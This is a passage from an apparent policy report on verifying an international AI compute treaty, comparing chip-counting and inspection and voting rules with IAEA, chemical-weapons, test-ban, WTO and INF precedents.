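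The IAEA measures the size of a diversion against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. According to Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, in *IAEA Safeguards*, the agency based its inspection goals before 1991 on this quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The significant quantity is a target for inspectors, and a government that diverts less than that to a weapon, such as 4 kg of plutonium, has still broken its agreement.

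The nearest equivalent for AI would be enough unverified computation for a forbidden training run, or 10^24 FLOP under the MIRI draft. Inspectors could convert this into a number of missing chips if they knew how long the chips might be gone before anyone noticed. At half speed, as before, the figures are these:

| Time before anyone notices | Missing H100s that could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP |
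|---|---|
| One month | About 770 |
| Three months | About 260 |
| One year | About 63 |

A body that counts chips every month can thus ignore losses that would be alarming if it counted them once a year. But it would have to add up the losses across a whole country, because a violator could take a few chips from each of many data centres.

Unlike a significant quantity of plutonium, this unit would shrink as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 63 chips in the last row would become 7 after two years. Some violations can't be usefully measured by quantity. A single stolen copy of a model's weights, or one discovery that makes training much cheaper, could matter more than a thousand chips. An AI treaty would therefore need a list of serious acts as well as a unit, and a quick way to revise both. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American website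 on national security, outlines a US-Chinese agreement on declaring large training runs in which the parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach. That seems wise, since after a suspected breach one party would be defending its own conduct.

### Three inspections or seven?

In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union each year. They asked for 12 to 20 visits, later for 8 to 10, and by February 1963 for seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept two or three.

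Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding about what the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered in private talks. Khrushchev believed Dean had offered two to four inspections, but Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, told him that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account of the negotiations.

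Washington had not derived its own number from seismology. At a White House meeting on 18 February, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara spoke of about 60 suspicious events a year and thought that six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) expected about 150 suspicious events and had never approved fewer than 12 to 20 inspections, a range they based on inspecting 20% of such events. Inspecting 20% of 150 events would take 30 inspections, so their range no longer matched their rule.

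Suppose that the Soviet Union hides five tests a year among the suspicious events, and that the inspectors choose events at random. Their chance of choosing at least one of the five tests is then:

| Suspicious events a year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (McNamara) | 23% | 47% |
| 150 (Joint Chiefs) | 10% | 22% |

Three inspections would do slightly better if McNamara's count was right than seven would if the Joint Chiefs' count was right. The disagreement inside the American government therefore affected the odds about as much as the disagreement with the Soviet Union did. In practice, inspectors could have improved these odds by concentrating on the most suspicious places. The Joint Chiefs opposed this because the Soviet Union could then have tested wherever the Americans thought a test unlikely.

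Choosing the right tremor was only one step in proving a violation, and McNamara listed four probabilities that the Americans had to multiply: that their instruments would register the test, that they would pick it out from other events, that the search area would include the test site, and that inspectors searching there would find proof. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith calculated the result for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The chance of discovering a violation was 1 in 100 with five inspections and fairly cautious assumptions, and 3 in 100 with six inspections and fairly generous ones. Smith would have preferred an unpoliced moratorium, with the United States ready to resume testing, to a badly inspected ban that made people complacent.

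Even at these odds the dispute mattered, because a violator has to consider its own chance of being caught. A technical letter in the Office of the Historian's collection distinguishes a "threshold of identification" from a "threshold of evasion". If the other side can identify a test of a certain size three times out of four, a cheat who wants to escape three times out of four must set off a much smaller explosion. A system that often fails to prove a violation may therefore still prevent larger tests. The importance of the smaller tests was disputed. CIA director John McCone believed that a carefully planned series could escape detection and teach the Soviet Union something useful.

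In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (1986), Kennedy's science adviser said that the exact number of inspections "really didn't matter". Wiesner recalled that most of his colleagues doubted any inspection would ever take place. He said they needed the right to inspect mainly to answer domestic opponents, who would otherwise claim that the Soviet Union was testing in secret. He thought five inspections would have been a good compromise, but senators had threatened to reject the treaty. Wiesner was a committed supporter of a ban and was speaking 23 years after the event, but the calculations of 1963 partly support him, since neither three nor seven inspections offered anything close to certainty.

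The Americans feared missing a violation, while the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies. The threshold formula leaves out another harm, that of having no treaty. According to *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by McCone, July 26*, in July 1962 McNamara weighed the danger of undetected Soviet cheating against the danger that nuclear weapons would spread if everyone went on testing. In *Arms inspection*, Finkelstein (1962) similarly wrote that perfect inspection was unobtainable and asked whether an imperfect system would be worse than no agreement.

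The negotiators never agreed on a number. When the final talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, so a compromise at five might have failed anyway. The treaty the three countries signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground testing legal. The War on the Rocks commentary describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. It recommends the episode as a lesson for anyone designing limits on AI, where negotiators could easily spend years arguing over what share of chip-hours may go unverified.

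### How the IAEA reaches a conclusion about a state

Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on the nuclear material that states had declared. The discovery of Iraq's undeclared activities showed that this was a poor way to find secret programmes. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the old system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. A clean report from such a system is very weak evidence of compliance. If 2% of states are violators and the error rates are those of the earlier example, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a violation from 2% to 0.2%. If inspectors would notice only one secret programme in ten, the probability falls only to 1.9%.

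The agency now judges each state as a whole, a method called state evaluation. A group of analysts for each country compares the government's declarations with inspectors' findings and other information, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other states. According to Hibbs and colleagues, the analysts list the country's acquisition paths, which are the technically feasible ways it could obtain material for a bomb, and look for signs of each step.

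Suppose a country has a research reactor and a plant that processes uranium. It could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract plutonium from them at another secret site. Inspectors can watch the plant and the reactor with established methods. To look for the secret sites, they might take environmental samples at research institutes or study the country's scientific publications. They may need to notice only one step to start asking questions, so the country has to conceal all of them.

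The analysts' conclusions then go through an internal review and a departmental committee to the IAEA's Director General, who reports to the Board every year. In 2018, the agency applied comprehensive safeguards in 174 states but concluded for only 70 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It had no comparable assurance about secret activities in the rest, but it did not accuse them of anything. An AI body would also need a category for states it can neither clear nor accuse, at least in its early years.

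Acquisition paths would apply quite well to AI. A company might buy chips through a front firm, install them in an undeclared building and train a model there, in which case analysts could look for missing chips and unexplained power use. It might also run forbidden training in a declared data centre that is supposed to serve customers, and analysts could then look for false logs. The separate sources would also help with the problem of shared errors, as long as analysts check that two reports don't come from the same tip.

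In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. The most practical is a database of open sources. The IAEA's version collects news, papers and company announcements automatically, and analysts check each entry by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission. It would be good at finding new data centres and large chip purchases but could rarely show what the chips were computing. Detailed hardware inventories, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA, would be more informative, but Krawec rates them much less feasible for now because no body has the authority to demand them.

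Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, though some violations may have gone undiscovered. He also observes that all of these systems grew out of weaker ones, and he recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI whose gaps the parties can close once they have the political will. But the comprehensive nuclear safeguards had been in use for about two decades when Iraq exposed their weakness, and the parties to an AI treaty may have less time to find and fix weaknesses.

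In 2012, several governments also complained that nobody had clearly explained how state evaluation works, and some feared that its conclusions would be biased and politically motivated. The Director General replied in later reports that the analysis deals with nuclear material and technical capacity and does not judge a state's intentions. Applied to the earlier example, this means analysts are not supposed to start with a figure above 2% for a government they distrust. But they also consider how far a state cooperates and what experience the agency has had with it, so its record still has some effect on the evaluation.

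Hibbs and colleagues complain that outsiders still find it hard to see how the IAEA's analysts weigh their evidence, and they ask the agency to publish more about the process. They also suggest that its annual report repeat the agency's 2002 statement that all safeguards conclusions are uncertain. An AI body could go further and state how probable it considers a violation, which would let the parties set a different response for each level of probability. The accused government would dispute the figure. At the IAEA, the analysts only supply the evidence, and the member states on the Board vote on whether it amounts to non-compliance.

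## Who decides under existing treaties, and what happened when the rules were tested?

The IAEA's Board can find a state non-compliant by a simple majority of the votes cast. Other treaties have different decision rules, and the most important difference is what happens when members can't agree. Under a consensus rule, any member can block a decision by objecting, which protects the accused state. If the default is reversed, a measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it, so the accuser benefits when they can't agree.

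| Decision | Who decides, and by what vote | If they can't agree | Deadline | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 Executive Council members can stop it | The inspection goes ahead | 12 hours | Never |
| Inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 Executive Council members must approve | No inspection | 96 hours | Never (the treaty is not in force) |
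| IAEA report to the UN Security Council | Majority of votes cast on the 35-member Board | No report | None | Six states since 1991, some more than once |
| Security Council sanctions | Nine of 15 members, with no permanent member against | No sanctions | None | About 30 sets of sanctions since 1966 |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran ("snapback") | One party to the 2015 nuclear deal starts it; nine votes and no veto can stop it | Sanctions return | 30 days | Once, in 2025, after a failed American attempt in 2020 |
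| World Trade Organization ruling | All members together can reject it | The ruling takes effect | 60 days, unless someone appeals | Hundreds |
| Appointment of the WTO's appeal judges | All members must agree | The seat stays empty | None | Blocked since 2017 |
| Suspending a member's rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Two thirds of votes cast by all members | No suspension | None | Once (Syria, 2021) |
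| Finding a violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Each of the two parties for itself | The dispute continues | None | Both accused each other; the treaty ended in 2019 |

### A chemical inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes it very hard to refuse an inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Under Article IX, the accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, has an Executive Council of 41 member states. The council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

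Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, but stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes. If both sit on the council, nine other members can keep the inspection going by abstaining or not attending.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries discussed an imaginary American request for a challenge inspection. In the organisers' scenario, the OPCW's council did not have the votes to stop the inspection, even though Russia, China, Iran and Cuba were all members. Getting the inspectors to the country was a harder problem. The OPCW wanted to send 30, but only two airlines flew there, and each had room for ten passengers per flight. The OPCW also had no separate budget for challenge inspections and would have had to cut routine ones to pay for this one.

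No government has ever actually made such a request, though several have made accusations. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither had asked for an inspection. Tucker expected that political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory inspection would influence any request. The convention requires a government requesting an inspection to submit the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its sources.

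An inspection may also disappoint the accuser. The convention's Verification Annex lets the accused state keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land, though they can watch the exits while they wait. They then have 84 hours to inspect the site. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find chemical weapons and more likely to notice a pattern of discrepancies.

Suppose a government is 60% sure that a site is illegal. Suppose also that inspectors would find proof at 30% of illegal sites. If they find nothing, the government should still be 51% sure. But the accused state would present the result as an acquittal, and other governments might be glad to agree. An accuser that already believes its own intelligence may see little to gain from requesting an inspection.

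In 2002, some officials already feared that challenge inspections would lose their credibility if nobody used them soon. No country has ever requested one, and this has made the first request a much bigger diplomatic step. The possibility of an inspection may still have discouraged some violations, but it does not seem to have made Syria declare all its sites. Syria declared 26 after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons activities, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

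An American law journal article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syria after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018. The council could hardly have blocked the request. But inspectors would have needed Syria's cooperation during a war, and the request would not have punished anyone.

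### Thirty votes for a nuclear inspection

In 1963, negotiators argued over how many inspections a test ban should allow each year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets no annual quota. Any member can request an inspection, and an Executive Council of 51 states votes on each request.

The council has 96 hours to decide, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The haste has a physical reason: after an underground explosion, the aftershocks fade and the radioactive gases decay. Once the inspection has begun, the voting rules change from one stage to the next:

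| Stage | Votes needed | If the council can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the inspection | 30 to approve | It doesn't start |
| Continuing after a progress report, due within 25 days | 26 to stop it | It continues |
| Drilling | 26 to approve | No drilling |
| Extending it beyond 60 days | 26 to approve | It ends |
| Ending it early, if the inspectors recommend this | 34 to refuse | It ends |

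The treaty's drafters thus put the main obstacle at the beginning. To prevent an inspection, a state has to persuade 22 council members not to vote for it, and abstentions have the same effect as votes against. Suppose 25 members support a request, 10 oppose it and 16 abstain. The request would fail under the test-ban treaty, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one. It would succeed easily under the chemical convention's rule, because stopping it would take 39 of 51 votes.

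The council's seats are divided among six regions, and the three largest groups hold 10, 10 and 9. Together they are one vote short of approving an inspection, so an accuser always needs support from at least four regions. This protects states against accusations from a single alliance, but it also makes inspections depend on governments that may not care much about a suspicious tremor on another continent.

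If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend the accuser's right to make further requests. Under the chemical convention's milder rule, that treaty's council considers whether an abusive accuser should pay.

Nobody knows how the 30-vote rule would work in a real dispute. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

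### The IAEA Board and the Security Council

The IAEA can't impose UN sanctions. That decision belongs to the Security Council, whose members Roberts calls "the court of last resort". Sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto them.

These are the Board's findings so far:

| State and year | What followed |
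|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | The Security Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm; it condemned the violation and kept its sanctions |
| Romania, 1992 | A new government had itself revealed what the old one did, and the Council took no action |
| North Korea, 1993 | The Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions until 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | Libya was already giving up its weapons programme |
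| Iran, 2005 | The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and sanctions followed in December |
| Syria, 2011 | The Council took no action |
| Iran, 2025 | The Board reported Iran in September 2026 |

Only the Iranian case of 2005 led to new UN sanctions within a few years. Romania and Libya hardly needed sanctions, so it is fairer to compare Iran with North Korea and Syria, over which the Security Council's permanent members disagreed.

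The Board reaches its own decisions more easily, because abstentions don't count. Its finding against Syria passed by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half of its 35 members supported it. Two other rules are stricter. The test-ban treaty requires 30 of 51 members, which corresponds to 21 of 35, and the OPCW's Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members for most important decisions. Here is how some of the Board's votes would have turned out under each of these rules.

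| Vote | For, against, abstaining | Majority of votes cast | 21 of 35 | 24 of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding against Iran, 2005 | 22, 1, 12 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Report on Iran, 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Finding against Syria, 2011 | 17, 6, 11 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Report on Iran, 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Some governments would have voted differently under another rule, because an abstention that defeats a resolution is harder to explain to allies. Even so, three of the four decisions might not have passed if they had required the votes of two thirds of all Board members.

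Even with this easy rule, the Board took 27 months from the first report of Iran's violations to find the country in non-compliance. In June 2003 the IAEA's Director General reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities, and in November he described years of concealment. The Board deplored this but made no finding. The United States wanted Iran reported to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany had just obtained an Iranian promise to suspend uranium enrichment, and they preferred to keep that threat in reserve and negotiate. The Board made the finding in September 2005, after Iran resumed uranium conversion that August. The first sanctions came 15 months later.

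The delay had some benefits. Iran enriched little or no uranium for most of that time, and inspectors learned a good deal about its programme. But Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator at the time, said the calm had helped Iran finish its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. A deadline would have forced the Board to choose earlier, and the Europeans might have lost their agreement as a result.

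The second Iranian case took a similar course. After its finding of June 2025, the Board put off the report three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, according to an opinion piece, ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance but sets no date. The Board finally voted on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but the resolution itself refers to 12 June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.)

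By then, Iran had refused inspectors access to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025, and told the Board that safe access was "materially impossible". It said it would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Russia and China voted against the report and joined Iran in stating that the decision had no legal basis. The Arms Control Association therefore thought the Security Council was unlikely to act.

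In February 2006, Russia and China had voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed within the year. The voting rules of the IAEA Board and the Security Council were the same on both occasions, so the change in Russian and Chinese policy explains the different prospects better than the IAEA's procedure does.

### Snapback

When Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, Western governments foresaw that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore provided that, if a party to the deal complained of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a new resolution to continue the relief. The new resolution would need nine votes and no veto, so Britain, for example, could bring the sanctions back alone by complaining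 and then vetoing it.

The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2020. It had left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 but argued that it could still use the procedure for restoring sanctions because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council held no vote on continuing the sanctions relief. The United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but most other governments ignored this, and the next US administration withdrew the claim.

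Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, started the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted nine to four against continuing the relief, with two abstentions (United Nations, *10,001st Meeting*). A week later another attempt to extend the relief failed by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

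Sanctions relief failed without a veto because it fell five votes short of the nine it needed. The reversed default still decided the outcome. Under the ordinary procedure, the nine governments that opposed relief would have had just enough votes to impose sanctions, but either Russia or China could have vetoed them.

Iran's ambassador called the September action "hasty, unnecessary and unlawful" and said Iran had no obligation to implement it, according to the United Nations' *UN / Iran Snapback*. Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the procedure by violating the deal themselves. France denied violating it. Russia and China also maintain that all the sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 reached its end date on 18 October 2025. The resolution did not name anyone to settle such disputes. It left each party to judge whether Iran's breach was significant, and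 it did not say whether a party that had broken the deal could still complain.

Russia and China then turned to the steps that the reversed default did not cover. Normally, a committee supervises UN sanctions and a panel of experts reports violations. In March 2026 the Iran committee had no chair because Council members could not agree on one, and the United States accused Russia and China of blocking its work. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that the Council had to vote on whether to hold the meeting before it could discuss the committee. In April, Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the expert panel. On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 members had voted for, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

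Britain's ambassador pointed out that the veto did not affect the sanctions. On paper, every state must still observe an arms embargo and a ban on missile technology. But Russia and China, which are among the countries best able to sell Iran weapons, say that no such embargo exists. Snapback gave governments that wanted to enforce sanctions a legal basis, but it could not make the others take part. Without a panel of experts, it is also harder to find out who is trading with Iran.

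### Reversed consensus in trade disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used a reversed default far more often. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because the members had to adopt it by consensus. Under the WTO's rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it, so adoption is automatic in practice.

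The WTO applies the same rule to retaliation. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can ask permission to raise tariffs against it, and only a consensus of all members can refuse. The retaliation may not exceed the harm the violation is causing, and it doesn't make up for losses before the ruling. It is therefore restorative in Iklé's sense, and the violator can keep what it gained during the case. The system nevertheless settled many disputes, perhaps because WTO members trade with one another every day and expect to be accusers in some cases and defendants in others.

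The WTO's founders kept ordinary consensus for appointing judges to its Appellate Body, so any single member can block an appointment. The body should have seven judges and needs three to hear an appeal. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, and the body could no longer hear new appeals.

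This also undid much of the automatic adoption of rulings. When a country appeals, the original ruling can't take effect until the appeal is over, which can't happen while the appeals body has no judges. Indonesia appealed in 2022 after losing a case to the European Union about its nickel exports, and the United States did the same in January 2023 after losing cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs.

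In 2020, some World Trade Organization members, including the European Union and China, agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. This helps only when both sides in a dispute have joined the agreement. Still, the reversed consensus rule, under which rulings were adopted unless all members agreed to reject them, worked for almost 25 years, longer than many arms control agreements last, before a member that disliked the results stopped it.

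### Blaming Syria without the Security Council

In 2015 the Security Council created a team from the UN and the OPCW to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed several attempts that October and November to extend the team's mandate, and the team had to close.

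Britain and other governments then took the matter to the OPCW's Conference, in which all members of the convention can vote and none has a veto. If the Conference can't reach consensus, it can decide by two thirds of the votes cast. Russia objected that only the Security Council had the authority to assign blame. In June 2018 the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff do so, 11 votes more than it needed.

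In April 2020 the new team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. That decision needed 28 votes and got 29. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW.

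The punishment was mild and came four years after the attacks. Bashar al-Assad's government remained dishonest about its weapons until it lost a civil war and fell in December 2024. The new government has cooperated with the inspectors, and the OPCW's members have restored Syria's rights. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the restoration.

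The formal finding was still an achievement. A veto had ended the earlier inquiry, and a majority restarted it in a body that already had authority over chemical weapons. That majority could also issue the 90-day demand and impose the suspension without Russia's consent. Nuclear inspectors have no such alternative, because the IAEA's member states can cut off the agency's assistance to a violator but can't impose general sanctions.

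Accused states sometimes sit on the body that judges them. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a 2023 election. When Russia stood again in 2025, the UK government argued in its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* that a state that breaks the convention should not help decide how to apply it. One hostile member has only a little influence under a two-thirds rule, but it would have much more under a consensus rule.

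### Two parties and no referee

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It let each side inspect the other for 13 years and set up a Special Verification Commission in which the two governments could discuss complaints. The commission had no neutral members and no vote, so it could not decide anything that either government opposed.

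In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and said that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 but settled neither complaint. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launcher and container and claimed a range of 480 km, just below the limit. American officials did not attend, because nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at it.

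In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It left the treaty in August 2019, five years after first publicly accusing Russia of a violation. By then its NATO allies had endorsed the accusation, but they were not parties to the treaty, so their support had no legal effect. An independent technical body could have helped determine the missile's range if both sides had let it watch a test flight. It would have been less useful if Russia had simply decided it wanted the missile.

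A referee is not always necessary. The Soviet Union eventually gave in over the Krasnoyarsk radar without one, but satellite photographs had left little doubt about the violation, and a new Soviet leader wanted better relations with Washington.

Most agreements between two states rely on the parties themselves. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, an output of a research sprint at Uppsala University, classified 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015 by who does the inspecting:

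| Who inspects | Agreements between two states (61 mechanisms) | Agreements among several states (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body set up by the treaty | 5% (with outside bodies) | 26% |
| An outside body | Included above | 21% |

The 95% figure represents 58 of the 61 mechanisms. International bodies run only 21% of all the mechanisms, but they run 9 of the 13 that handle challenges to a state's compliance. About 43% of the mechanisms run by international bodies therefore handle challenges, compared with 5% of those the parties run themselves.

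Chennery and colleagues conclude that the credibility of institutions matters in adversarial cases. That is plausible, but their figures don't prove it. Two states that want to inspect each other have little need for an institution, while a treaty with 190 members could hardly have every member inspect all the others. The data also count mechanisms rather than inspections, so challenge inspections for chemical weapons would count even though nobody has used them. The work came from a short online project and has not been peer reviewed. For AI, Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight between governments and laboratories while states prepare an international inspectorate.

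The data also cover only who inspects. American inspectors could count Soviet missiles very accurately, and each government still judged its own conduct.

### Where the deadlock moved

Snapback and the OPCW's votes on Syria both produced decisions that a veto would have blocked under the Security Council's ordinary rules. The OPCW could carry its decisions through because each stage needed only a two-thirds majority. Snapback removed the veto from a single step, so Russia and China could use it again as soon as the Council had to extend the expert panel. By reversing the default, snapback changed the legal position but moved the deadlock from the sanctions to their supervision.

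At the WTO, the deadlock is now over appointing judges rather than over rulings. The IAEA's majority rule produces findings that a consensus rule would have blocked, but it leaves the main disagreement to the Security Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, the difficulty now lies with the accusing government, which has to decide whether an inspection is worth a diplomatic quarrel. The test-ban treaty's rule has never been used.

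Treaty drafters can deal with some of this by looking for every later step that needs agreement. They could let judges and committee chairs stay in office until the members choose successors, and make an expert panel's mandate last as long as the sanctions it monitors. Governments may refuse to sign such a text because they expect to use these steps to correct a body that makes mistakes. The American complaint that the WTO's judges had exceeded their powers was not absurd, and under a fully automatic system the United States might have left the organisation.

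Voting rules also can't make members pay. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year. At that year's Conference, Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Greg Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, told Reuters that the shortage would prevent the OPCW from starting such an investigation.

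## How does verifying AI development differ from verifying other treaties?

Nuclear and chemical inspectors look mainly for things a state should not have, such as undeclared plutonium or sarin. Inspectors under an AI agreement would mostly find chips that their owners may lawfully keep. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control because arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas it sees AI as a general-purpose technology and the real contest as being over chip factories, computing power, talent and energy.

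The draft agreements limit chips and computation, which inspectors can count, instead of trying to count AI systems. But a count of chips proves much less than a count of missiles does, and the treaty body may have only days to act on it.

### One chip, many uses

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Dual use can't be the only difficulty in verifying AI development, because nearly every weapon has a related civilian technology and states have limited many of those weapons anyway.

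*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies and finds that two properties matter: how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Integration matters because inspectors of a widely used technology see many things unrelated to the treaty.

| | Few other uses | Used throughout the army and the economy |
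|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states could tolerate | Cyberweapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspectors need to look closely, because a civilian enrichment plant resembles a military one, but they learn little about a country's other military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no danger to West Germany's security beyond its nuclear industry. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction by its guns and armour.

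Vaynman and Volpe class AI among the hardest technologies to control and expect efforts to do so to face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest rules on behaviour instead, because other states could detect violations from their effects. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Such rules would therefore not help those who fear that an AI system could escape human control.

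That forecast concerns military uses of AI, however. If a treaty forbids every training run above 10^24 FLOP, inspectors don't need to know whether an army or a hospital ordered it. They still have to find out how large the run was, and whether the chips were training a model or only running one for users.

How fast a state can convert civilian equipment to military use also affects how easily others can tell the two uses apart, according to Vaynman and Volpe. Converting a shipyard takes a long time and foreign observers can watch, but a state can convert a data centre by loading a different program. The treaty body therefore can't infer a violation from a building's existence and must rely on evidence about what the chips computed. Most of that evidence comes from the accused state's own machines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector standing next to a computer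 learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

A state that opens its data centres to show that it is complying with an agreement may also reveal secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating, but it must not reveal so much about a state's weaknesses that its rival would do better to break the agreement and exploit them. When no level of access satisfies both conditions, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would be better off with one.

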